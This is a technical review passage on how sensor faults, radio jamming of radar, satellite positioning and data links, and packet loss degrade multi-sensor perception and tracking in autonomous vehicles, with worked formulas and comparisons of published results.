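Lost frames may also do more harm than a camera crash because all six images can vanish at once. If each camera loses frames independently, this happens about a third of the time at the highest severity, whereas a crash always leaves one camera working. The gaps between the two faults are only 2 to 3 points, and the results include no measure of spread. When the lidar is faulty too, lost frames still do more harm in five of six comparisons, and the sixth is almost a tie.

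HIMap outperforms MapTR on clean data but does worse under both faults. With either fault, it also scores far below its fallback baseline, the lidar-only version, which scores 44.3 with a single laser scan and 64.3 with several combined. The comparison is less clear for MapTR, whose lidar-only version scores 33.4 with one scan, just below its fused scores under the faults, but 55.6 with several.

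The same benchmark gives conflicting figures for HIMap when every camera is blank. The results table lists an mAP of 50.7, but the three class scores beside it average 54.0, and the text reports a drop of 68.9, which would leave about 5. If the table is right, HIMap does better with every camera blank than with some images missing, which would be strong evidence that partial data can be worse than none. MapTR does worse with every camera blank, scoring 22.5, than with some images missing.

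### Repairing features before fusion

Retraining a detector is expensive, and a company may not want to alter one that it has already approved. Thai and colleagues leave the trained detector unchanged and insert small networks just before the point where it merges its sensors. For the camera, each one computes

repaired features = original features + γ × correction

The correction is computed from the original features, and the learned weights γ start at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as before. Training uses artificially corrupted data and changes only the added networks, which are optimised to improve the final detections rather than to recreate a clean image. The lidar version builds several alternative sets of features and moves the original features partway towards them at each location. Neither version requires the fault to be identified during operation.

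Their fullest test used KITTI, an older driving dataset, with 20 kinds of corruption at five severities. Adding both repairs to a detector called Focals Conv-F raised its average AP for cars from 73.7 to 77.0. Most of the gain came in bad weather, where AP rose from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow, from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog. RoboFusion, a system trained separately for robustness, has a much higher published score in snow (85.3). Repair therefore recovers only part of what a new design might.

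On nuScenes the benefit was much smaller. Repair raised MoME's average mAP under corruption from 62.2 to 63.2. It improved the score in 11 of 21 conditions, including crosstalk, where mAP rose only from 10.8 to 16.3. With no lidar at all, repair lowered mAP very slightly, from 42.4 to 42.1, because there were no features left to correct.

Thai and colleagues also report that average retention across six sensor failures rose from 80.1 to 81.4 percent. About half of that increase comes from a lower score on clean data. Each full test on KITTI used a single training run. The repair networks were trained on artificial corruptions, so the gains may not carry over to unfamiliar faults.

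A system can also correct bad sensor features after merging them. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that corrects the combined map, and reports mAP gains of 1.2 percent with missing cameras and 4.4 percent in low light. This approach is simpler to install than correction before the merge, but the bad features have already mixed with the good ones.

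### Weighting, routing and the cost on clean input

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each sensor is and reduce the influence of the less reliable one. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a system that labels the objects and surfaces in a three-dimensional scene. The system measures how far the two sensors' features diverge and gives unreliable camera features less weight. When sensors failed, its score dropped by 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for an existing system.

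Disagreement between sensors does not by itself identify the faulty one, just as two conflicting readings in a Kalman filter do not. Giving the camera less weight is therefore right only if the camera is at fault.

Routing goes further by sending the work to a specialized part of the model. MoME does this separately for each candidate object. *SARFusion* (2026) combines an estimate for the whole scene with evidence about each object, because fog affects everything in view while an obstruction may hide just one car.

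A learned router may add little to the specialists it combines. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tests a router that blends two specialists. With the lidar gone, it reached an mAP of 32.8, compared with 31.6 for always using one specialist. Routers can also pick the wrong specialist. MoME scored 10.8 under crosstalk, but it could probably have scored around 40 by sending every object to its camera specialist, since it scored 42.4 without lidar.

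The simplest remedy is to include faults in the training data, which adds no computation when the detector runs. Whether it works depends on the detector's design. Liang and colleagues retrained two detectors on scenes in which the lidar missed some objects. In tests with that fault, BEVFusion's mAP rose from 40.8 to 50.3, while TransFusion's fell from 38.1 to 37.2.

Training on corrupted images helps more with some faults than with others. When Xie and colleagues trained camera-only detectors this way, BEVFormer's nuScenes detection score (NDS) rose from 0.186 to 0.381 in snow, but only from 0.315 to 0.327 with missing cameras. They warn against training on corrupted images before running their benchmark, because it would then no longer measure how detectors handle unfamiliar faults.

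Some of these remedies have a matched comparison on clean data:

| Remedy | Detector | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with sensors removed | SB-BEVFusion | NDS 0.703, mAP 0.669 | NDS 0.697, mAP 0.674 |
| Training on corrupted images | BEVFormer (cameras only) | NDS 0.517 | NDS 0.517 |
| Training on corrupted images | PETR (cameras only) | NDS 0.455 | NDS 0.426 |
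| Repair before fusion | Focals Conv-F, on KITTI | AP 85.9 | AP 86.0 |
| Repair before fusion | MoME | mAP 71.2 | mAP 70.7 |

Apart from PETR, the costs are around half a point or less. Repair also takes time, adding about 6 milliseconds to MoME's 255.

The evidence on weighting and routing is less direct. *Perception Beyond the Visible* reports performance on clean data comparable to that of a strong existing system, at six times the speed. MoME has the highest mAP on clean data of the seven fusion detectors that Thai and colleagues compare, so routing does not have to reduce accuracy. However, the comparison does not include a version of MoME without its router.

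None of the remedies covers every fault. For a car that may lose a whole sensor, training with sensors removed has the best support, and adding repair for bad weather would be reasonable. Neither protects against faults like crosstalk, where the false points look enough like real data to mislead the network.

### Synthetic faults and real ones

Most of these corruptions are synthetic. Software darkens an image, deletes laser points or draws snow into a scene recorded in good weather. Xie and colleagues checked their image corruptions against real conditions by training a camera-only detector on daytime scenes and testing it on real night scenes. Its NDS was 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night. Adding synthetic corruptions to the training data raised the night score to 0.125, so the synthetic images evidently resemble real darkness in some way, but most of the gap between day and night remained.

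Faults that last for several frames are harder to simulate. When Hao and colleagues combined several laser scans, they corrupted each scan separately. They note that the result is not consistent over time, whereas a real fault would be.

None of these tests involves a radio attack. The missing-sensor results could apply to a remote camera whose radio link is jammed, but only if the software detects that the images have stopped and does not keep reusing the last one.

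## How does jamming degrade radar, satellite positioning and data links?

The harm jamming does to a radar, GNSS receiver or data link depends largely on the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S), the received jamming power divided by the received power of the wanted signal. At 0 dB the two powers are equal, and at 10 dB the jamming is ten times stronger.

### The jamming-to-signal ratio

Suppose a radar is tracking an aircraft that carries its own jammer. The radar's pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the range. The jamming makes only one trip and weakens with the square. The received powers are

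S = Pt Gt σ A / ((4π)² R⁴)

J = Pj Gj A / (4π R²)

and dividing one by the other gives

J/S = 4π R² Pj Gj / (Pt Gt σ)

- R is the distance between radar and target, in metres.
- Pj and Pt are the transmitted powers of the jammer and the radar, in watts.
- Gj and Gt are their antenna gains towards each other, as plain ratios and not in decibels.
- σ is the target's radar cross-section in square metres, a measure of how much of the pulse it reflects back.
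- A is the effective area of the radar's receiving antenna. It cancels because the echo and the jamming arrive from the same direction.

Suppose a hypothetical radar has a power of 10 kW and a gain of 1,000, and its target has a cross-section of 5 m² and carries a 1 W jammer with a gain of 1. The jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is 25 (14 dB) at 10 km and 100 (20 dB) at 20 km, because doubling the range quadruples the ratio, which adds 6 dB. The jamming and the radar echo have equal power at about 2 km, so the jammer hides the target better at long range than at short range.

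The formula assumes free space, matching polarisation and a jammer that transmits only within the radar's receiving band. It also describes the signals before processing. A radar that adds up 100 samples of an echo in step gains 20 dB against random noise, which in the example would move the point of equal power from 2 km to 20 km.

GNSS satellites are roughly 20,000 km or more from the receiver, so the strength of the wanted signal hardly changes. Doubling the distance to a jammer on the ground therefore lowers the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) by 6 dB. On a data link, J/S rises by 6 dB if the distance to the sender doubles or the distance to the jammer halves.

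### Why "jamming on" is not enough

If the aircraft flies from 20 km to 5 km with its jammer at constant power, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) falls by 12 dB. If the test log recorded only "jamming on", a single score would combine results from mild and severe jamming. The tester should record J/S throughout the run and sort the results by it. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (2025) gives a separate distribution of simulated receivers' position errors for each J/S. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) reports the ratio for Jammertest, an open-air trial, where it exceeded 24 dB, about 250 times the signal power, over distances of up to 73 km.

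Two jammers of equal power can also have different effects if their waveforms differ. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) tested low-cost receivers against three forms of 50 W jamming: a steady tone, a tone that swept across 6 MHz, and a signal modulated with a pseudorandom code. Software that used GPS measurements to classify the interference was right 99 percent of the time for the steady tone and 95 percent for the other two. With one receiver, accuracy fell to 50 percent under the sweep and the pseudorandom code because the software labelled the jamming as spoofing. A fusion system that responds differently to jamming and spoofing would have responded wrongly half the time in those cases.

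### Noise and false targets in radar

*Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) separates noise jamming from deceptive jamming. Noise jamming raises the background level in the radar's receiver until the echo no longer stands out. Deceptive jamming captures the radar's pulse, alters it and sends it back, which creates false objects or shifts the apparent position of a real one. This is radar spoofing, although radar engineers call it jamming.

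Each false echo is a copy of the pulse with its own strength, delay and frequency shift. One microsecond of extra delay makes an object appear 150 m further away. The frequency shift changes its apparent speed. Some deceptive jamming floods the radar with false targets, which clutter the display and can overload the processor. Another kind places a false echo on top of the real one, then slowly moves the false echo away so that the tracker follows it. Each step is small, so the false echo usually stays within the tracker's gate and is not rejected.

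The jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is a better measure of severity for noise jamming than for deception. A false target has to exceed the radar's detection threshold, but Calatrava and colleagues point out that it does not have to be stronger than the real echo. Above the threshold, more power may change little, so testers learn more from the number of false targets and their distance from the real one.

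The effective J/S also depends on bandwidth. Many radars jump between frequencies, so a noise jammer has to either follow the jumps or cover the whole band. If it spreads its power evenly over 100 times the receiver's bandwidth, only 1 percent gets in, and the effective J/S is 20 dB lower than the formula gives. A jammer that sends back a copy of the radar's own pulse keeps its power within the receiver's bandwidth, and the processing that favours real echoes over noise also favours the copy.

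### Learned detectors and classifiers for jammed radar

Machine learning has two main uses here: finding targets despite the jamming, and identifying the type of jamming so that the radar can respond.

In *A Model and Data Dual-driven Approach for Multitargets Detection under Mainlobe Jamming*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study jamming that enters through the radar's main beam and overlaps the target echoes almost completely in time and frequency. Making the antenna insensitive in that direction would remove the echoes too. Their algorithm instead treats the received signal as a sum of target echoes, jamming and noise, and tries to separate them.

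Jamming can be separated from targets only if it has a recognisable structure. If it could take any form, every possible arrangement of targets would fit the data. Guo and colleagues therefore train a diffusion model on jamming with no targets present. This kind of network learns to turn random noise into realistic examples of its training data. In use, the algorithm alternates between estimating the jamming and the targets, assuming that most distances contain no target. They tested it on simulated comb jamming (steady tones scattered across the radar's band) and real clutter (unwanted background echoes), and report better detection than existing methods.

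This design needs samples of the jamming in advance, so its most important test is an unfamiliar waveform. It also uses a constant detection threshold, which Guo and colleagues base on the receiver's sensitivity. Many radars raise their threshold when the background gets stronger, to keep the false-alarm rate steady. With a constant threshold, any jamming that the algorithm fails to remove can cause extra false alarms, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same J/S.

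*AWSPNet* (Jia, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that distinguishes real targets from several kinds of deceptive jamming, including dense clusters of false targets, pulses that the jammer chops up and repeats, and false echoes that pull a track away. The network examines the raw signal before the radar's usual matched filter, because that filter turns false targets into peaks that look like real ones. A wavelet transform extracts features, an image network refines them, and the last stage picks the class whose typical example is closest.

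AWSPNet reached an accuracy of 90.45 percent at a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 dB, where the noise is four times as strong as the signal. That ratio measures noise, not jamming, so the result cannot be compared directly with J/S figures. High accuracy also does not guarantee that a classifier detects targets. With ten equally common classes, one of them a real target, it could score 90 percent without recognising a single target. A classifier that always picks the closest known class will also mislabel a new type of jamming as a known one. Jia and colleagues warn that such models often do much worse on signal settings absent from their training data, and that large labelled collections of real jamming are often impractical to assemble.

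A simpler classifier can come close to a neural network in accuracy when the classes are few and distinct. In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to sort jamming into noise aimed at the radar's frequency, false targets and dense clusters of false targets. Their network beat two other neural networks by 2.5 and 14.51 percent in overall accuracy, but it beat a support vector machine, a much older method, by only 1.41 percent.

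### A GNSS position that shifts without a warning

GNSS signals reach the ground weaker than the receiver's own noise. The receiver recovers each one by comparing what it picks up with the satellite's known code and adding up the match over time. Jamming makes this match less distinct. Strong jamming stops the receiver from reporting a position, which other software can easily detect. Under moderate jamming, a cheap receiver may keep reporting positions that it marks as valid but that are wrong by one to several metres. These errors resemble spoofing more than noise or missing data, and a shift of 1 or 2 m would easily pass the 5.8 m gate in the earlier van example.

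Kesić, Blatnik and colleagues (2025), in *JaGNet*, measured the effect of jamming on satellite positioning in the laboratory. A simulator fed satellite signals by cable into a u-blox MAX-M10S, a low-cost receiver common in fleet tracking, and a second generator added one of three jamming signals (one tone, three tones or a wideband signal) at one of six powers. For each of six fixed locations and eleven railway and bus routes, they made five recordings at each of the 18 jamming settings and five without jamming, for a total of 1,615. The true position is always known because the simulator sets it.

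JaGNet is a small neural network that works from the receiver's ordinary output. It represents the receiver as a hub connected to each visible satellite and tracks changes in signal strength over 10 seconds. It identifies the type and power of the jamming and estimates how far the position has shifted. It corrects the position only if it has detected jamming.

The table gives the average position error in centimetres at the fixed locations, before and after correction. JaGNet had no training data from the location being tested.

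| Jamming power at the generator | One tone | Three tones | Wideband |
|---|---|---|---|
| −70 dBm | 123 → 37 | 171 → 35 | 163 → 42 |
| −65 dBm | 112 → 25 | 178 → 34 | 176 → 32 |
| −60 dBm | 114 → 31 | 174 → 39 | 175 → 30 |
| −55 dBm | 125 → 46 | 180 → 49 | 179 → 39 |
| −50 dBm | 230 → 72 | 187 → 88 | 189 → 55 |
| −45 dBm | 215 → 118 | 249 → 141 | 225 → 108 |

With single-tone jamming, the uncorrected error stayed roughly level up to −55 dBm and then nearly doubled. The other two waveforms caused larger errors at low power but a smaller rise as power increased. Under three-tone jamming, the receiver lost most of the GPS satellites at every power and relied mainly on BeiDou, the Chinese system, which may be why extra power made little difference. The jamming powers are generator settings, and a coupler weakened the jamming before it reached the receiver. Subtracting the satellite signal's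 −130 dBm from these settings would therefore overstate the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) at the receiver.

### The same jamming, fifty times

Even in a controlled laboratory, the same jamming can affect a receiver differently each time. In *Evaluating GNSS Receiver Resilience*, Blatnik and Batagelj (2025) repeated a test 50 times on another cheap receiver, the GP-01, with identical simulated satellites, location and jamming. The reported positions agreed until the jamming began, then drifted apart by a different amount in each run. Blatnik and Batagelj attribute this to the receiver's closed software, which has several defences against jamming. Which defences start, and when, can depend on what the software is calculating at that moment.

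The average error of Kesić and colleagues' newer receiver also varied between runs, from 138 to 217 cm across five runs at one location with three tones at −50 dBm. This 79 cm spread is slightly larger than the rise in the table's three-tone column, where the error grew from 171 to 249 cm over a 25 dB increase in jamming power. A tester who made only one run at each power could therefore find that the error rises, stays flat or falls as jamming increases.

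A single run also can't show whether one receiver is better than another, or whether a new defence works. Judging from the spread of those five runs, the average of five runs is uncertain by roughly 15 cm and the average of 50 by about 5 cm. Blatnik and Batagelj recommend restarting the receiver from a known state before each run and analysing the repeats statistically. A fusion test has the same problem if its GNSS data come from a real receiver. Replaying one recorded drive through the fusion software many times would reuse the same receiver response each time and make the result look more certain than it is.

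### How well JaGNet detects and corrects

JaGNet detected 99.9 percent of jammed 10-second windows at the fixed locations, with no false alarms. On the routes it detected 99.8 percent, with a false alarm rate of 1.0 percent, or about one false alarm every 17 minutes. At the lowest jamming power it detected 99.5 percent of windows at the fixed locations and 98.8 percent on the routes. The receiver's built-in jamming monitor flagged every window with one or three tones, but only 7 percent of those with wideband jamming at the fixed locations and 4 percent on the routes. Fusion software that relied on this monitor would have accepted most of the positions affected by wideband jamming without warning.

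Kesić and colleagues also tested JaGNet on unseen jamming by leaving one type out of the training data. It still detected every window with three tones or wideband jamming, but only about 80 percent of those with a single tone. After training only in the laboratory, JaGNet detected 97.7 percent of windows at Jammertest in which satellite signals had weakened by at least 10 dB, and 23.2 percent of those with a drop of 3 to 6 dB. A plain threshold on signal strength did as well on the larger drops (98.5 percent) but worse on the smaller ones (12.9 percent).

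The correction reduced the average error at the fixed locations by 67.5 percent, from 175 to 57 cm. Subtracting one constant offset, the average shift in the training data, reduces it to 68 cm, so most of the improvement doesn't require a neural network. All the recordings simulate the same date and time, and the six locations are in Slovenia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, so the satellites were in nearly the same places in the sky throughout. The same offset might not work an hour later, when the satellites have moved.

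JaGNet has a clearer advantage on the routes, where it cut the error from 335 to 120 cm, compared with 264 cm for the constant offset. But the network had trained on earlier runs of the same routes with the same jamming. It reduced the error by only 3.3 percent on a bus route outside its training data, and by 33.5 percent on a new railway line. With ten recordings of the new route, these reductions rose to 56.2 and 47.3 percent. This could suit a railway, where trains repeat the same journey and the track's position is known, but it would help a delivery drone much less.

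### From bit errors to lost packets

On a data link, jamming causes the receiver to misread bits. If a packet has no error correction, a single wrong bit makes it useless, and the receiver discards it. With n bits in a packet, a bit error rate of p and errors that occur independently,

packet loss rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A data link sending 8,000-bit (1,000-byte) packets loses about 8 percent of them at a bit error rate of 0.00001, 55 percent at 0.0001 and nearly all at 0.001.

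A small increase in jamming can stop a data link almost completely. For binary phase-shift keying, a simple way of putting bits on a radio wave, the standard formula gives a bit error rate of 0.00001 when each bit's energy is 9.6 dB above the noise density and 0.001 when it is 6.8 dB above. If noise-like jamming far outweighs the receiver's own noise, 2.8 dB more jamming causes this rise in errors and increases packet loss from 8 percent to nearly 100 percent. A vehicle would experience that increase in jamming by moving from 100 m to 72 m from the jammer.

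Message size also affects loss. At a bit error rate of 0.0001, cutting packets from 8,000 to 800 bits reduces the loss from 55 to 8 percent. The large maps of learned features that some vehicles exchange for mid-level fusion are much less likely to arrive complete. A map of one million bits fills 125 packets of 8,000 bits, and even at a bit error rate of 0.00001, the chance that all of them arrive is about 1 in 22,000. A position report that fits into one short packet could still get through.

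Real links add redundant bits so that the receiver can correct some errors. Suppose a code can repair up to 20 wrong bits anywhere in an 8,000-bit packet:

| Bit error rate | Packets lost without coding | Packets lost with coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 55% | almost none |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | 0.01% |
| 0.002 | nearly 100% | 13% |
| 0.003 | nearly 100% | 76% |
| 0.004 | nearly 100% | 98% |

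Coding lets the link withstand stronger jamming, but it also makes the link fail more abruptly. In this example, the loss rises from 0.01 percent to 98 percent over only about 1.3 dB.

The timing of bit errors can matter as much as their number. If a jammer transmits in short bursts and all the errors fall within a tenth of the packets, an average bit error rate of 0.001 destroys about 10 percent of uncoded packets, whereas evenly spread errors would destroy nearly all of them. But bunching can also defeat an error-correcting code by putting more errors in each affected packet than the code can repair.

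For these reasons, performance can appear to decline much more gradually when plotted against packet loss than when plotted against jamming power. In Fan and colleagues' test of a car with a roadside camera, detection declined gradually as the share of lost data rose from 30 to 70 percent. On the uncoded link above, only about 0.7 dB of extra jamming raises the loss rate from 30 to 70 percent. Intermediate loss rates may therefore occur only within a very narrow range of jamming power.

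### A robot that switches links

In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming via Spectral Perception*, Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) measured how jamming a data link affects a moving robot. The small wheeled robot received its commands over Wi-Fi while driving 60-second laps of a one-metre square. Eight seconds into the first lap, a transmitter 2 to 4 m away jammed its Wi-Fi channel with a single tone for 5 seconds.

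A radio receiver on the robot monitored the channel. Software computed five features of the spectrum, including average power, peak and the share of the channel in use. It passed them to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The software reported jamming after three positive results in a row. A simpler version used a fixed power threshold instead.

Barajas and colleagues compared three ways to recover. Two used a single Wi-Fi adapter, which had to disconnect, find the other frequency band (2.4 or 5 GHz) and log in again. The third kept two adapters connected, one on each band, and only rerouted outgoing data.

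| Detector | Recovery | Average recovery time | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Reconnect one adapter | 6.00 s | not compared |
| Random forest | Reconnect one adapter | 2.55 s | 2.84 cm |
| Random forest | Switch to second adapter | 0.14 s | 0.60 cm |

The second adapter cut the path error, measured as the root-mean-square distance from the robot's path without jamming, by 79 percent. Barajas and colleagues also write that the worst lap with two adapters beat the best lap with one, but by their own figures its error was larger (0.88 cm versus 0.70 cm), though the average improvement is still large.

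The recovery times exclude the delay before the software detects the jamming. Barajas and colleagues measured this delay at about 0.6 seconds with the fixed threshold. If the random forest takes about as long, the robot is without commands for roughly 0.7 seconds rather than 0.14. This robot moves less than 5 cm in that time, but a car at 10 m/s would travel 7 m.

The study also tested only one jammer setting, so it does not show how performance degrades as jamming gets stronger. Even at that setting, the changing distance alone could vary the received jamming by up to 6 dB, and the Wi-Fi signal at the robot also varied. Without J/S or the packet loss rate, another laboratory could not reproduce the severity, and a stronger jammer might give different recovery times. Switching bands works only if the second band is clear. A jammer that covered both bands, or followed the robot from one to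 the other, would defeat it, and Barajas and colleagues leave such jammers to future work.

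## How much packet loss and delay can tracking survive?

A tracker that misses a message has to rely on its own prediction, and its uncertainty grows until the next message arrives. How many messages it can lose depends on how fast the uncertainty grows and on what counts as failure. Control theory gives an exact limit for one simple case, but that limit concerns an average, and a real tracker usually fails sooner and for other reasons.

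### The critical arrival rate

In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues studied a Kalman filter that receives each measurement with a fixed probability λ, the arrival rate, so the packet loss rate is 1 − λ. They proved that for an unstable system, whose errors multiply from step to step unless a measurement corrects them, there is a critical arrival rate. The filter's expected error covariance (the variance, extended to several quantities at once) stays bounded if λ is above this rate and can grow without limit if λ is below it.

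A system with a single quantity shows where the threshold comes from. Each step multiplies the true value by a constant a and adds a random disturbance with variance Q. As before, P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the sensor's error. The next prediction has a variance of

- a²P + Q, if no measurement arrives;
- a² × PR / (P + R) + Q, if one does.

PR / (P + R) is always smaller than R, so a single measurement brings the variance below a²R + Q, however large it had become. Without a measurement, the old variance grows by a factor of a². Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives a lower and an upper limit on the average:

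average next P ≥ (1 − λ)a² × average P + Q

average next P ≤ (1 − λ)a² × average P + λa²R + Q

Both limits multiply the old average by (1 − λ)a². If this factor is below 1, the average stays bounded, and if it is 1 or more, the average grows forever. The boundary is therefore

critical λ = 1 − 1/a²

With a = 1.25, an error grows by 25 percent per step and the critical arrival rate is 0.36, so the filter can lose almost 64 percent of its measurements. With a = 2, the critical rate is 0.75. For systems with several quantities, a becomes the largest growth factor (the largest absolute eigenvalue of the system's matrix). The formula then gives a lower bound on the critical rate, which is exact in some cases, such as when only one growth factor exceeds 1.

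The proof assumes a filter that recalculates its gain after every gap, but some simple trackers keep the gain fixed to save computation. Sinopoli and colleagues also give a formula for fixed-gain trackers. In their example, with a growth factor of 1.25, fixing the gain at the value suited to perfect reception raises the critical arrival rate from 36 percent to about 45 percent.

A short test may not reveal the threshold. Sinopoli and colleagues plot the error of this system over 500 steps at two arrival rates. Their text gives the rates as 0.3 and 0.4, one on each side of the threshold, but the plots are labeled 0.1 and 0.15, both below it. The labels are probably right. At an arrival rate of 0.4, the longest gap in 500 steps would typically last about ten steps, long enough for an error to grow ninefold, whereas the scale of the milder plot runs to 1,000. The plots show that a few more measurements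 greatly reduce the error, but they probably do not show a jump at the threshold.

### The threshold depends on the error measure

In this example, k lost measurements in a row multiply an error by 1.25ᵏ, and the chance of losing k in a row is (1 − λ)ᵏ. The mean squared error diverges when the squared error grows faster with k than this chance shrinks. A measure that gives large errors less weight has a lower threshold. By the same reasoning, the mean of the absolute error raised to the power n has a critical arrival rate of 1 − 1/|a|ⁿ. With a = 1.25, that rate is 20 percent for the mean absolute error, 36 percent for the mean squared error and 59 percent for the mean fourth power. The median error stays finite at any arrival rate above zero.

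At an arrival rate of 30 percent, two testers could therefore correctly report different results for the same filter, one that the average error is finite and the other that it is infinite.

Route-planning software has more use for the probability that the error stays within a limit than for the mean squared error. With the example's noise values (Q = 1 and R = 2.5), the filter's typical error exceeds 10 only after eight losses in a row. It is above that limit 5.8 percent of the time at an arrival rate of 30 percent and 1.7 percent of the time at 40 percent. The mean squared error goes from infinite to finite between these two rates, but the share of time above the limit changes smoothly. That share doesn't reflect how large the error gets in the worst gaps, which is reasonable if the machine would stop using the track long before the error got that large.

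### A van has no critical rate

Trackers for road vehicles usually assume that an object keeps a constant velocity apart from small random accelerations. Each step changes the position by the velocity times the time step and leaves the velocity unchanged. Both growth factors are therefore 1, and the formula gives a critical rate of 1 − 1/1² = 0.

The formula gives only a lower bound here, but the true value is zero, so any arrival rate above zero keeps the mean squared error finite. During a gap of k steps, uncertainty about the speed adds a term proportional to k² to the variance of the position, and the random accelerations add one proportional to k³. The probability of such a gap shrinks exponentially with k, which eventually outweighs the growth of both terms. The filter needs two messages to estimate the speed, but the probability of a long wait for two also shrinks exponentially.

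Finite can still be far too large. Suppose that after each message from the van, the car's typical error is 1 m in position and 0.5 m/s in speed, and that random accelerations add 0.1k³ m² to the variance over k seconds. The variance after k lost messages, at one message per second, is then

1 + 0.25k² + 0.1k³

The typical error is 4.4 m after five lost messages, 11 m after ten and 54 m after thirty. With the simpler filter used earlier, which knew the van's speed, it was 3.6 m after ten and 5.7 m after thirty.

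The tracker would probably delete the van's track long before the thirtieth lost message. A designer can set it to wait longer, but the gate widens while it waits. After eight losses in this example, the 99 percent gate extends 21 m in each direction. If another vehicle is 20 m ahead of the van, the car's lidar could match that vehicle to the van's track. The filter would then report a small uncertainty again, as if it had found the van. Waiting longer therefore reduces lost tracks but increases wrong matches, and the theory's average error does not include either kind of failure.

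### The same loss rate, in bursts

The rule for deleting tracks makes the pattern of losses as important as their number. Suppose the tracker deletes the van's track after five missed messages in a row. The table compares two links with the same average loss. One loses each message independently. The other alternates between perfect reception and bursts of total loss that last five messages on average. The typical error exceeds 3 m once four messages in a row are lost, and the last two columns give the share of time this happens if the tracker never deletes the track.

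| Messages lost | Average time to deletion, independent | Average time to deletion, bursts | Time above 3 m, independent | Time above 3 m, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 hours | 2 minutes | 0.01% | 5% |
| 30% | 10 minutes | 36 seconds | 0.8% | 15% |
| 50% | 1 minute | 19 seconds | 6% | 26% |
| 70% | 17 seconds | 12 seconds | 24% | 36% |

At 10 percent loss, the tracker keeps track of the van for more than a day on the link with independent losses, but for only two minutes on the link where losses come in bursts. The difference shrinks as the loss rate rises, because independent losses then also often occur in a row. Testing with only independent losses is therefore most misleading at low loss rates, where the results look safest.

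Bursts also change the critical rate for unstable systems. Sinopoli and colleagues assumed independent losses and left correlated ones to later work, but their scalar argument extends easily to them. If r is the chance that a burst ends at the next message, the burst continues for k more messages with probability (1 − r)ᵏ, so the mean squared error stays finite only if (1 − r)a² is below 1. With a = 1.25, r must exceed 0.36, so bursts must average fewer than 2.8 messages. If they average more, the mean squared error diverges even on a link that loses only 1 percent of its messages overall.

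### Filling gaps in shared features

No such formula exists for cooperative perception with neural networks, in which vehicles and roadside units share learned features instead of positions. Its tolerance for packet loss and delay has to be measured by testing.

In *Interruption-Aware Cooperative Perception for V2X Communication-Aided Autonomous Driving*, Ren, Lei and colleagues (2023) tested how interrupted communication affects detection, and they describe their work as the first on the problem. (V2X stands for "vehicle-to-everything", radio communication between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users.) They gave every link between two participants the same chance of failing at each time step and plotted detection performance against that chance. On V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, the performance of ordinary fusion fell considerably as failures became more frequent, while that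 of their own system, V2X-INCOP, fell less.

V2X-INCOP uses past data to make up for missing messages. It stores the merged feature maps from the last few time steps, and a network uses them to predict the current map. The system then merges this prediction with the messages that did arrive, as if it had come from one more vehicle. During training, a second network that receives every message provides the target for the first network's predictions. Communication failures are rare at the start of training and become more frequent as it goes on.

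Ren and colleagues report gains over a single vehicle, averaged across the failure rates they tested, of up to 14.06 percent on OPV2V and 13.9 percent on V2X-Sim, both simulated, and 12.07 percent on DAIR-V2X, which uses real road data. A single vehicle is the right fallback baseline, but these averages do not show the failure rate at which the gain disappears.

The failures in this test are also easier to handle than those on many real links, because each one is independent of the last. At a failure rate of 30 percent, the probability that a given link fails three times in a row is only 2.7 percent, so the maps in memory are nearly always recent. A long burst of failures would force the network to predict from older and older maps.

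Ren and colleagues vary what they call the packet drop rate, but each "packet" is a vehicle's whole message. If that message fills 125 radio packets, as in the previous section's example, and is useless unless all of them arrive, a packet loss rate of 0.3 percent is enough to lose 30 percent of messages. Fan and colleagues' test with a roadside camera instead deleted queries for single objects, so 30 percent loss means a different amount of missing data on each curve.

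### What a real vehicle radio can deliver

*CooperScene* measured throughput, delay and packet loss on commercial C-V2X radios instead of assuming losses. C-V2X is a cellular standard for direct links between vehicles. Three cars and a roadside unit, each with a lidar and one of these radios, recorded 24 scenes at intersections, motorway ramps and car parks. The detectors ran afterwards on the recorded sensor data with a simulated C-V2X link.

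The next table shows the results when a car receives data from all three partners. The AP values are for cars at a minimum overlap of 0.5.

| Method | Data per frame | Time to send it | AP over C-V2X | AP with an unlimited link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30.0 MB | 107 s | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| CoBEVT | 1.50 MB | 12.4 s | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| V2VAM | 1.27 MB | 11.3 s | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| ERMVP | 1.04 MB | 5.2 s | 0.56 | 0.81 |
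| V2X-ViT | 1.01 MB | 10.0 s | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The lidars produce ten frames per second, and even CoSDH can't send them that fast. V2VNet takes nearly two minutes to send one frame, and most of the cars in that frame will have left the area by the time it arrives.

The limited link also changes the ranking. CoSDH has the lowest score with unlimited capacity but the highest over C-V2X, because it sends the least data. A developer who chose a method from the last column would pick ERMVP, which scores lower than CoSDH over C-V2X.

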